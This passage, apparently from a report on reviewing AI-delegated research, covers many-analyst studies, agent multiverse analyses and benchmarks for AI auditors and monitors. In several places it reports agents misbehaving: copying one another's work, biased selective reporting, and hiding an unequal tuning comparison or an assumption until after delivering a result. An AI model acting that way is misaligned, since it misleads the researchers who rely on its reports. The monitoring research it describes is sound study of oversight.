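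*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes the same distinction among competitive programmers. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for signs of AI use, such as more correct first attempts and fewer quick rounds of debugging. It then linked these users to the entrants in two major competitions that supervise contestants in person and prohibit AI. The patterns are consistent with the qualifying rounds letting in people who use AI alongside their own practice and keeping out those who use it instead of practising.

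These studies measured how well people solve problems, and the ability to review someone else's solution might be more robust or more fragile. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a paper on freelance workers, argues that catching a plausible-looking bug can take more seniority than writing the function. If so, reviewers may need the skill that comes from writing even more than writers do. The paper also notes that engineers on staff can build judgement through degrees, employer-funded training and a culture of code review, while freelancers have much less of this support. A researcher who delegates her experiments but still discusses methods with colleagues every week may therefore keep her judgement longer than one who works alone with agents.

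There is less evidence that AI-assisted code is harder to take over. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), 75 participants worked by hand to change a program that someone else had written with or without AI assistance. The experiment found no clear evidence that the AI-assisted programs were more efficient to change. The researchers still worried that developers who generate large amounts of code with little mental effort would understand it only shallowly. Naur had a similar fear about programs whose authors had left.

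Repeat reviewers' comments at Microsoft became more useful, which suggests that reviewing can itself be practice. It is probably poorer practice than writing code, because an author whose program crashes learns immediately that she misunderstood something, whereas approving a bad choice usually has no visible consequence. Researchers could test this by planting the same choices in code for two groups of reviewers, only one of which still writes some experiments by hand. Until someone does, good performance by today's reviewers is weak evidence of how well people will review if they learn research after agents have taken over most of the coding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* likewise argues that, for work in general, records of AI use are much better evidence of how people apply existing skills than of whether anyone is acquiring new ones.

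## Finding out whether a choice changes the result

A reviewer may notice a choice, understand it and know its alternatives, and still be unable to tell whether it changes the result. That depends on what result an alternative would have given, and usually nobody has run one. In the study of spelling mistakes, the model refused 10 of 100 questions in one condition and 30 in the other, and scored 80% in both on the questions it answered. Counting refusals as wrong lowers the scores to 72% and 56%, a gap of 16 points. If the model had refused 10 questions in both conditions, both scores would have fallen to 72% and the conclusion would have stayed the same. The line of code that drops refusals is identical in the two cases, so a reviewer can't tell from reading it whether dropping them changed the conclusion.

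### People with the same data

In many-analyst studies, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams one soccer dataset and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence of this and 9 did not.

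Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that the data couldn't test it. About a quarter of the numerical estimates were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive.

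In *Non-Standard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2023) call this kind of disagreement a nonstandard error, meaning the spread of estimates across analysts who all have the same data. They measure it by the interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the estimates. A standard error, by contrast, describes how much an estimate would vary if the same analysis used a different sample of data.

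In "Nonstandard Errors", 164 finance teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same 17 years of trading data. Each team chose its own measure and estimated the average change per year. One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed. The median estimate was −1.1%, and the nonstandard error, which is the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, which corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points. For this hypothesis, the choice of analysis therefore added about twice as much uncertainty as the sample did.

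The time scale was one influential choice. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some that compared days and months found that it had increased. The researchers also paid teams for accurately guessing how widely the estimates would vary, and most teams guessed too low. The teams had just made these choices themselves, so even people who know an analysis well can't reliably tell how much its choices matter.

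### Whether a reader could have predicted the results

If the choices recorded in a study's code explained most of the disagreement, an informed reader might be able to predict the effect of changing one. Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions behind 1,261 statistical models and tested how well 107 of the more common decisions explained the results. The design of the analysis explained 2.6% of the total variance in the estimates. After they added the researchers' expertise and beliefs, 95.2% of the variance was still unexplained.

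Breznau and colleagues suspect that much of the rest came from decisions "so minute that they often do not even register as decisions". But the figure doesn't prove this, because recorded decisions can also affect results in combination, and the data allowed the statistical model to include only a few combinations. In a simulation of 2,304 analyses, 23 decisions explained just over 16% of the variance. The simulation had no unrecorded decisions, so much of the remaining variance presumably depended on how the decisions combined.

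In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses. They had two main measures of immigration and six of policy support, covering subjects from housing to health care, so he would have been surprised if the results had agreed. He adds that much of the variation was within single teams' results and that most estimates were close to zero. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Engzell's point is a good reason not to judge social science by this study, but the study is still relevant to delegated research because people often give an agent a question that is just as loose.

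#### 150 agents and six hypotheses

AI agents make it easier to trace the disagreement, because they leave complete records and researchers can run many of them under the same conditions. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) adapted the finance experiment for 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks an index of large American companies. It had to choose its measures, write the code, and estimate and report six annual trends. The researchers isolated the agents from each other because, in trial runs, agents had found and copied one another's work.

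In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao calculated how much of the variance in the agents' estimates a single choice could explain.

| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Nonstandard error, in points | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | +5.84% | 10.69 | Dollar value or number of shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.21% | 0.43 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
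| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | −10.31% | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility within the day | +3.08% | 0.54 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Realized spread (gross profit of those who offer to trade) | +4.75% | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

A reviewer who knew that the fund's share price had risen could have predicted, without running anything, that the result for trading volume would depend on whether it was measured in dollars or shares. When the price rises, the dollar value traded can grow even as the number of shares traded falls. The 90 agents that measured dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, and the 60 that counted shares found a decline of about 4.6%. All of these estimates were statistically significant.

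A choice can explain most of the variation in results and still matter little. The choice between logarithms and raw values accounted for 88% of the variance in the estimates, but the estimates were very close together and all 150 agents found a decline.

Market efficiency is harder to judge by reading the code. Many agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price movement predicts the next and should be near zero in an efficient market. The median change was +1.6% a year among agents that used its absolute value and −0.6% among those that kept its sign. If autocorrelation goes from −0.05 to −0.08, its absolute value rises while its signed value falls, but both rise if it goes from 0.05 to 0.08. The reviewer can see from the code which version an agent used, but she needs the data to know whether the choice reverses the trend.

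#### Agents with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and social policy. For each question, they gave 20 agents one belief and 20 an opposing one, and told all 40 to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

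Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive effects of immigration on support for social policies, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative ones. The average gap was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views. The two groups of agents got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked a model to report. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link between immigration and attitudes.

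The researchers also collected 4,392 models of the immigration question that had passed an AI review, including models from agents without an assigned belief. About 71% gave a negative estimate. No single choice determined the sign, but the most influential was how to measure immigration. Models that used the number of immigrants in a country were much less likely to give a positive estimate (odds ratio 0.11), while those that used the change in that number were much more likely to (odds ratio 5.3).

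A machine-learning program could predict the sign of an estimate quite well from a description of all the choices in a model. Given one randomly chosen positive result and one negative result, it would rank the positive one as more likely to be positive 92% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.6% that Breznau and colleagues could explain using the same kind of data, because Miao and colleagues predicted only whether an estimate was above or below zero. Their program could also take account of complicated combinations of choices, and it may have benefited from near-copies, because each agent fitted many similar models.

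The program had learned from thousands of models that agents had already run. Its success suggests that the recorded choices contain most of the information needed to predict the sign, but someone reading a single analysis doesn't have those other results to learn from.

### What review does to the disagreement

Bertran and colleagues tested whether reviewers could reduce the disagreement by removing bad analyses, using 4,946 runs by agents based on four language models. The questions concerned red cards in soccer, the effect of AI assistance on programming time, and the link between television news and political views. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, so agents couldn't disagree because they were measuring different things. The estimates for the television question still ranged from negative to positive. Agents had chosen different regression methods, numbers of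 control variables and ways to calculate standard errors, and had combined election years differently.

Some agents received neutral instructions. Others were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and two groups were told to look for analyses that supported it. An AI auditor then read the full record of each run and rejected runs with invalid methods or invented results. It rejected 53% to 57% of runs from the two groups told to look for support, and 21% to 23% from the other groups.

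This reduced the influence of the instructions but didn't remove it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical group and the group most strongly encouraged to find support, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The auditor helped against aggressive searching, but many of the remaining analyses were defensible and still gave conflicting results.

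Miao and colleagues found much the same when they asked reviewers to look for major methodological errors. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses. The researchers also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field review a sample of 40, with three reviewers per analysis. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40, though individual reviewers often disagreed. Analyses from both sides of each question passed.

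These reviewers saw a summary of each analysis, with its outcome, sample, controls and method, which is about what readers of a published paper see. They could judge from this whether the analysis was acceptable, but not whether an equally acceptable one would have given the opposite answer, because they couldn't see the 99 models the agent had fitted and not reported.

Gao and Xiao let their agents revise their work after reading comments from two AI reviewers. About 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but the nonstandard error changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis, because the revisions had no common direction. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, disagreement fell by 80% to 99%.

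That is weak evidence of progress, because the agents seem to have copied whichever good report they noticed, without settling which measure was better. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Feedback reduced the nonstandard error among the human finance teams by 47% over four stages. Some of that reduction may also come from imitation, which does little to show which analysis was right.

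Agreement between agents can also come from a shared habit. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 of them counted shares. The nonstandard error for volume was 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. A researcher who ran only the OpenAI agents would have seen almost complete agreement on a choice that reverses the answer.

People may try methods that no agent does. In the human experiment, 58% of teams calculated changes from one period to the next, which none of the 150 Claude agents did. In *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) later gave AI systems the same instructions as the 164 human teams. According to slides by his co-author Yu (2026), the AI estimates varied less than the human ones, and the two distributions differed for all six hypotheses.

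### Trying the alternatives

The direct way to find out whether a choice affects the result is to change the choice and rerun the study. A multiverse analysis runs the study with every reasonable combination of choices. Ten choices require 1,024 runs if each has two options and 59,049 if each has three.

Changing one choice at a time takes only ten extra runs, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. In the chain-of-thought experiment with the 500-token limit, a fifth of the responses reach the limit and count as wrong, so the technique scores 56%, compared with 60% without it. If the code also accepts an answer only after the label "Answer:", and the model omits this label in exactly those long responses, then neither raising the limit nor accepting unlabeled answers will improve the score on its own.

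If the reviewer raises only the limit, the long responses finish, but the code can't find their answers. If she removes only the label rule, the responses still stop before they reach an answer. The score stays at 56% both times, so she would reasonably conclude that neither setting matters. If she changes both, the score rises to 70% and the technique comes out ahead.

Testing every pair of changes as well takes another 45 runs, for a total of 55 beyond the original. A reviewer can also try combinations at random. If a tenth of the 1,024 combinations reverse the conclusion, 30 random draws have a 96% chance of including at least one that does. If only one combination reverses it, the chance is about 3%. A small sample can therefore expose a fragile conclusion fairly reliably, but it can't rule out a reversal.

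#### Multiverse analysis by agents

Gao and Xiao used agents to run multiverse analyses of ten published papers in information systems, finance and economics. One agent listed the choices in each paper and their alternatives, and another rejected the alternatives it judged invalid. The ten lists contained 1,857 options in total. The agents then varied four to eight of the most important choices in each paper, kept the others fixed, and produced 1,755 estimates.

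Alternative analyses usually gave an effect in the published direction, but it was often not statistically significant. For one paper, all 216 alternative analyses gave a positive effect, as published. With the published definition of the outcome, 58% of the distinct estimates were significant, but with another definition only 2% were. For each of the eight papers where at least one analysis supported the published conclusion, changing a single choice changed the share of analyses that supported it by at least 15 percentage points.

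The papers didn't discuss many of the most influential choices. In three of them, the authors wrote that a particular choice didn't materially affect the results, but the new analyses of their data found that it did. So a reviewer can't always rely on the authors' assurance that they checked. The ten papers weren't a random sample, and an effect can lose significance just because a study has too little data, so these results show what a multiverse analysis can find but not how often published conclusions are fragile.

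Someone also has to judge which alternatives are reasonable. When a model from OpenAI repeated the whole process, its overall verdict matched the original one on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. In the fourth, the first process had controlled for existing trends in every analysis, but the OpenAI model never proposed that control. The OpenAI model found that 46% of analyses supported the conclusion, compared with 10% in the first process.

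Miao and colleagues suggest reporting how unusual a result is among the acceptable alternatives. Their *m*-value is twice the share of those analyses that give a result at least as far towards the same extreme. If 100 of 4,000 analyses gave an effect at least as large as the reported one, its *m*-value would be 0.05. They found that 13.5% of the analyses by the human immigration teams had *m*-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws. They interpret this as consistent with selective reporting. It could also mean that people use reasonable methods that the agents didn't use, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods absent from the agents' models.

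#### Finding choices nobody listed

Gao and Xiao started their multiverse analyses from a list of choices, but a researcher can also use repeated runs to find choices she hasn't noticed. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them decide whatever it didn't specify. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the unwritten choices that came up made little difference to the estimate.

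If the estimates had varied widely, the researchers could have compared the code from different runs to see which choices were responsible. Comparing code only when estimates vary lets researchers skip the search for silent choices that don't affect the result. This works only if the agents choose differently, and 34 of the 35 OpenAI agents made the same choice about trading volume. Using several models and asking some agents for unusual but defensible methods should produce more varied choices.

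### When running them is affordable

Agents have made this kind of check very cheap for studies that analyse existing data. The experiment with 164 human teams took about 27 person-years. Gao and Xiao spent $1,558 on their 150 agents, including both rounds of revision, and the experiment took about 25 hours. Their multiverse analyses cost a median of $56 per paper. Miao and colleagues paid about 1.6 cents for each model their agents fitted. At that price, fitting all 1,024 combinations of ten choices with two options each would cost about $16.

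Checking takes little work because the data already exist and fitting another regression takes little computing. Many choices about how to evaluate a language model are also easy to check, since nobody has to train the model again. In 2023, the AI company Hugging Face investigated why its public ranking gave some models unexpected scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. One version of the evaluation code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, and another compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each answer. LLaMA 65B scored about 64% with the first and 49% with the second, and the order of some models changed. Anyone with the model could find the difference in its score by running both versions.

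Testing a choice about training takes much more computation. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared two methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The newer method, PPO, usually outperformed the older TRPO, and its main claimed advantage was a simpler way to limit how much the program changed at each step. But the standard code for PPO also contained smaller additions, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the size of the steps. The researchers trained programs with and without these additions and found that the additions accounted for most of PPO's better performance.

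They identified nine such details but had enough computing power to test every combination of only four, which meant 16 combinations instead of 512. Each combination required training new programs, which learned to control simple simulated bodies and were tiny compared with current language models.

Suppose a training run costs $20,000. Results often vary with the random numbers used in training, so a careful team might train each setup five times. Testing the original setup and ten changes, one at a time, would take 55 runs and cost $1.1 million. Testing all 1,024 combinations of those changes would cost more than $100 million. A team could test the choices on a smaller model first, but a choice that makes no difference there may matter in a larger one.

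For the largest models, a team may be unable to do even one more training run. It can save the finished model and its outputs so that reviewers can still test choices about prompts, response limits and scoring. But to judge whether a different mix of training data would have changed the conclusion, the team has to rely on smaller experiments and on arguments untested at full scale.

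## How well AI reviewers find consequential choices

A researcher who can't read all of an agent's code, or pay to rerun a study under every alternative, can ask another AI system to look for the choices that matter. An AI reviewer can read every file, and reread it if the first pass finds nothing. Its usefulness depends on its false alarm rate as well as the share of consequential choices it finds, because someone has to investigate every flag.

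### The price of a higher catch rate

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both rates for AI auditors on short Python functions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the functions from text descriptions. The model and the auditors could see some tests for each function, but not a second, hidden set. Dong counted a function as defective if it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, so the auditors faced only defects that ordinary testing had missed. A researcher is in a similar position when an agent's code runs and produces a plausible table.

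The main auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, caught an average of 10.7% of the 110 defective functions in a single reading. Dong also had it read each function eight times and counted a function as flagged if any reading found a fault serious enough to block it. This raised the catch rate to 30.0%, but it also flagged 16.0% of the 150 correct functions. The eighth reading added about two percentage points to the catch rate, so more readings would probably catch more defects, but they would also flag more correct code.

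The auditor's instructions mattered at least as much as the number of readings. Adding a one-sentence instruction to find what the visible tests don't cover raised the catch rate over eight readings to 60.9% and the false alarm rate to 36.7%. Both rates also depended on what counted as a flag. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported a blocking fault in only 4 of the 110 defective functions, but it made some criticism of 59.1% of them and of 34.0% of the correct ones. A reviewer can reach almost any catch rate by objecting more often, so the catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

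The wording of the task description had a large effect on how well an AI auditor judged scientific code. Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that breaks research problems from 16 fields into steps, each with numerical tests written by scientists, which the auditor did not see. When the description opened with the whole research problem, the auditor caught 87.7% of the defective steps over eight readings but also flagged 68.7% of the correct ones, some of them because they didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then reworded the description to name the step and gave the auditor the same programs again. False alarms fell to 36.0% of correct steps, and the catch rate fell to 72.8%.

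Suppose a study has 100 such steps and 20 of them are defective. At these rates, the researcher would receive roughly the following flags.

| Task description and readings | Defective steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Share of flags on defective steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 18 | 55 | 24% |
| Single step, eight readings | 15 | 29 | 34% |
| Single step, one reading | 12 | 16 | 44% |

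With the better description, going from one reading to eight adds about 15 flags, but only about 2 of them are on defective steps. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, the researcher spends more than seven extra hours to find those two. This may be worthwhile for a safety assessment but not for a pilot study.

Some of these false alarms may have been fair criticism. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode that found self-contradictory specifications and tests that reject correct solutions, so some of the "defective" and "correct" labels behind these percentages may be wrong.

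Haiku, the model that wrote the code, was a much weaker reviewer of it than the main auditor. With the reworded task, Haiku caught about 26% of the defective steps and flagged 18% of the correct ones. This doesn't prove that models are more lenient with their own work, because Haiku is smaller than the main auditor and Dong's system also generated its answers with different settings. But Dong cites research by Chen and colleagues in which AI judges preferred their own answers, which did harm when those answers were wrong. A researcher who asks an agent to review its own choices should expect less from it than from a strong model by another developer.

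### When the specification doesn't settle the answer

Many of the defects that the auditors missed may not have been errors. Suppose a function must return the most common word in a text, but its description doesn't specify which word to return in a tie. If the hidden tests require the tied word that appears first and the code returns the one that appears last, the function counts as defective, even though a reviewer who compared it with the description would find nothing wrong.

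Three auditor models, with 20 readings between them, all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective functions. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of these (77%), the description didn't determine the output that the hidden tests required. In most of those 44, the code reflected one implementation choice and the tests happened to require another.

If the raters are right, a more careful reader might still miss these cases, because the missing information isn't in the code or the description. The most an auditor can do is point out that the description doesn't say how to handle ties and ask what the researcher wants. Dong's auditors had to decide whether to block the code, so they had little reason to ask about a choice where either option might be fine. A researcher who wants auditors to report choices probably has to ask for them separately from errors.

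The 77% figure is weak evidence, though. The raters judged the functions after the results were known, and an earlier classification of the same 57 functions had attributed most of the misses to inputs that the visible tests did not include. Neither rater was a person. One was the AI agent that ran the study under Dong's direction, and it was not blind to the claim being tested. The other was one of the three auditors whose misses made up the 57.

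A third model, not one of the auditors, judged that the description left the answer open in 38 of the 57 functions the auditors missed (67%) and 23 of the 53 they caught (43%). The difference could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percentage points. When the model saw a function twice, it gave the same answer in only 7 of 11 cases.

Dong then tested whether filling the gap would help. For 32 of the missed functions, Dong gave a model the inputs on which the code failed, but not the expected outputs, and had it add one rule to the description. An auditor then reread the same code and correctly diagnosed 9 of the 32 defects, compared with none under the original description and none when the addition was an irrelevant passage of the same length. The nine successes came from only five programming problems, so chance could still explain the result (p = 0.06).

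In 23 of the 32 cases, the rule the model added contradicted the hidden tests, and the auditor diagnosed none of those defects. A written rule may therefore turn a choice into an error that an AI reviewer can find, but only if it is the rule the researcher wanted. Because the model usually guessed wrong, researchers have reason to write such rules themselves.

### Choices in whole projects and long sessions

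Most functions in Dong's first experiment were only a few lines long. AgentMonBench, the test that Sun and colleagues built for AI monitors, uses whole software projects and long records of agents at work. It has three parts with 100 examples each.

The SpecGAP part deleted requirements from the task documents, 484 in all, and the monitor had to list important behaviours that a document no longer specified. The SilentSwap part made five changes to each project's code. Each change had to pass the project's existing tests but fail a new test, hidden from the monitor, that the original code passed.

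FeedbackTrace comes from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The researchers looked for points where a user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and cut off the record just before the objection. The monitor had to name the decision the user should confirm. In one example, an agent's cleanup at the end of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

#### How the monitors scored

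For SpecGAP, the main score combines precision (*P*), the share of the monitor's findings that match a deleted requirement, with the catch rate (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A partial match counts as half. Suppose a document lacks five requirements and the monitor reports eight findings, of which three match fully and one partially. Then *P* is 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44, *R* is 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.70, and the score is 0.54.

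SilentSwap has a stricter score for understanding. A monitor gets 1 for correctly explaining all five changes in a project, 0.5 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. A separate score measures how much the lines it points to overlap with the altered lines. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor gets 1 for naming the decision the user objected to, 0.5 for naming part of it, and 0 otherwise. Two AI judges assigned all of these scores except line overlap, which a program calculated.

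Sun and colleagues also tested whether organising the evidence would help the monitor. A program without AI grouped related pieces of evidence, such as a condition in the code, the operation it triggers and the result, and linked the groups in a graph. The monitor then read selected parts of this graph along with the original text. The table gives the median and best scores among eight models.

| Task | Median, original material | Best, original material | Median, with graph | Best, with graph |
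|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find requirements left open | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Locate the altered lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Explain the changes | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Name the decision the user objected to | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The graph helped monitors find the right lines much more than it helped them explain what had changed. Sun and colleagues traced the failures of three models that used it. In the two parts based on code, the monitor had the relevant code in view for at least 69% of the misses. In the real sessions, it had the evidence in view for all of them. Better search would therefore fix only a minority of the misses, because most came from failing to understand what the evidence meant.

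Session length also affects AI reviewers. When three models acting as monitors read the original session records, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. With the graph, the figure for the longest third rose to 53%. This result suggests that an AI reviewer may overlook more in a long record than in a short one, even though it can open every file in an overnight run.

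#### Whether the monitor knows when to stay silent

The scores for real sessions overstate what a monitor can do alone, because it was told that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 of these sessions with 50 that contained no such decision and asked three models to tell them apart. With the original records, GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions with such a decision and 36% of those without one. Kimi K3 flagged 50% and 40%, and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly all sessions of both kinds, at 90% and 88%.

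With the graph, GLM-5.3 improved to finding 54% of the consequential choices, with false alarms in 16% of sessions. Kimi K3 improved to 58%, with false alarms in 30%, but Luna still raised false alarms in 84%. Even the best of these reviewers would miss nearly half the choices a researcher might object to.

The eight models ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so newer models allowed more reasoning may do better. AI models and human reviewers judged which requirements and decisions were important, but nobody checked whether an alternative would have reversed a study's conclusion, so the benchmark measures something slightly different from consequential choices in research.

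#### Five research tasks

Sun and colleagues tested a setting closer to research. They added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and instructed it to review ambiguities, changes of plan and final results. They adapted five tasks from documented problems and ran each once with the review and once without.

In one task, the plan asked for the best setting of a classifier but didn't say whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Without the review, the agent chose a setting that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% and cut recall from 100% to 33%. It explained its assumption only after delivering the result. With the review, it asked the user first. In another task, the agent without the review compared two training methods after trying one setting of the first and well over a hundred of the second. It recommended the second without mentioning the difference. The agent with the review also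 ran an unequal search, but it reported that the gain might come from the extra tuning.

The review exposed the main problem in all five tasks. But the researchers had picked tasks with known problems, and they tested the graph and the instructions together. The instructions alone might have produced much of this result by showing the agent what to look for.

### Planted faults and real ones

SilentSwap, like many tests of reviewers, uses planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Dong's auditor flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted faults, but only 33 of 110 with faults from Haiku's own attempts. The two sets involved different programming problems, so planting may not explain the whole difference. The difference is still large enough that near-perfect scores on planted faults are not convincing evidence that a reviewer can find natural ones.

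Other research that Dong cites fits this pattern. Chelate and Heuer found that AI reviewers caught planted flaws in statistical analyses almost every time, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In Baumgärtner and Gurevych's *SciCoQA*, the best models found 46.7% of real mismatches between scientific papers and their code. The catch rate is probably lower for silent choices, which a paper doesn't mention.

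### What a simple program catches better

AI reviewers are also poor at some checks that an ordinary program can do easily. Dong prepared 280 small tables of scientific data, planted a fault in half of them, and wrote a checking program based on the tables' documentation. The program caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables and raised no false alarms. The AI auditor caught 65 and raised 4 false alarms. Together, the program and the auditor caught 112.

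The auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the outcome column, because finding these requires comparing many rows. But it caught some faults that require understanding what the numbers mean. In one table, it flagged a mean radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres. The value was in the wrong unit.

The results were similarly divided for reports of results. A program that traced each number in a report to its source caught all 49 cases where the report, the results file and the log did not match. It caught none of the 25 cases where all three contained the same wrong number. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct number from the code. It also flagged 12 of the 74 reports that were meant to be sound, but 8 of those flags were correct because the experimenters had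 made mistakes in preparing the material.

When an agent makes a choice without reporting it, the records usually still agree with each other. If it drops a third of its data without saying so and then reports the result accurately, every number will trace back to its source. A program could count the data records before and after each step, and an AI reviewer could then judge whether the reason for any large drop makes sense, but neither check replaces the other.

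### Auditing hundreds of analyses

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) combined AI auditors with automatic checks on a much larger scale. They studied 324 papers that draw on 13 natural experiments, events such as a change in the law that affect some companies and not others. For each paper, agents rebuilt the data where necessary, tried to reproduce the main estimate, and re-estimated it under a median of 192 combinations of choices. A separate agent then compared the code for these alternatives with the plan and recalculated three randomly chosen estimates.

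In the first round, these auditors reported that the code for 49 papers, or 15% of the total, had errors that made the estimates unreliable. They reported less severe but serious problems for 186 papers. Other agents had to fix all the most severe errors before a paper's results could count. At the end, 108 serious problems in 69 papers remained unresolved, partly because later rounds sent these problems back for repair only if the audit had also found a more severe error. Fourteen of them could change the estimates, and the rest affected only the statistical tests, the diagnostics or the documentation.

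Nobody knows how many errors the code contained, so we can't calculate a catch rate from these counts. But agents wrote all of this code by following a detailed written plan, and auditors from the same model family still found major errors in about one script in seven. Skipping such an audit because the plan was clear is a considerable risk.

#### Picking out the choices that matter

The study also gives some evidence on whether AI can identify consequential choices in advance. For each paper, an agent listed every choice it could find (a median of 26). Another agent then selected four to eight as the most important, before anyone had run the alternatives.

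Of the 306 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, 50 (16%) had a selected choice that decided the result, meaning that at least half of the analyses supported the claim under one option and at most a tenth did under another. In one paper, the AI auditor had accepted three statistical methods for studying laws that states adopt at different times. All the analyses using one method supported the claim, compared with 81% using another and 2% using the third.

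For 83 of the 306 papers, either all of the analyses supported the claim or none did, so none of the selected choices affected whether the claim was supported. The agents kept the unselected choices fixed, so we don't know how many consequential ones they overlooked.

The agents also had to decide which alternatives were reasonable. In 259 of the 324 papers, the agent excluded at least one option that the authors had used, usually because it considered the option invalid. Putting these options back raised the average share of supporting analyses only from 23% to 26%. A single agent judged each paper once, and another might have excluded different options.

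### Finding a fault and repairing it

If AI reviewers can find bad choices, agents might be able to correct their own work before a person sees it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a broader experiment. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The agents could submit drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

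Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI reviews had already raised many of the same objections. One paper examined how well people can control a language model's character traits. Its human reviewer thought the five main traits the agent had chosen looked hand-picked. The AI reviewer also called them hand-picked, and "the friendliest possible case". In the other paper, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in data. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would help. The human and AI reviewers both objected that this conclusion didn't follow from the failures.

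The agents didn't use this criticism well. The separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They rarely reconsidered the data or methods behind the problem, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

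Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generator-verifier gap, since the AI reviewers recognised faults in work that the agents couldn't improve enough. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To measure the gap, the researchers would also need to test whether the AI reviewers accept good papers.

The reviews also listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A researcher who received the same list would still have to work out which faults threatened the conclusion.

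An agent can do some of that work if it tests its objections. In one of the Codex tasks, the review by Sun and colleagues revealed that a backup procedure had changed how the experiment generated random numbers, which made the comparison with an earlier method unfair. The agent restored the original procedure and ran the new method again. The objection was correct, but the new method still did better, scoring 28.6 against the earlier method's 42.6 on a measure where lower is better.

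## What a check costs beside the work it checks

When a colleague or an AI reviewer flags a choice, the researcher still has to take time to decide whether it matters. How long the whole check takes depends mainly on how many choices she reads and how many she stops to judge. She can pass over a harmless default in seconds, but a doubtful scoring rule may take her ten minutes.

### A simple cost model

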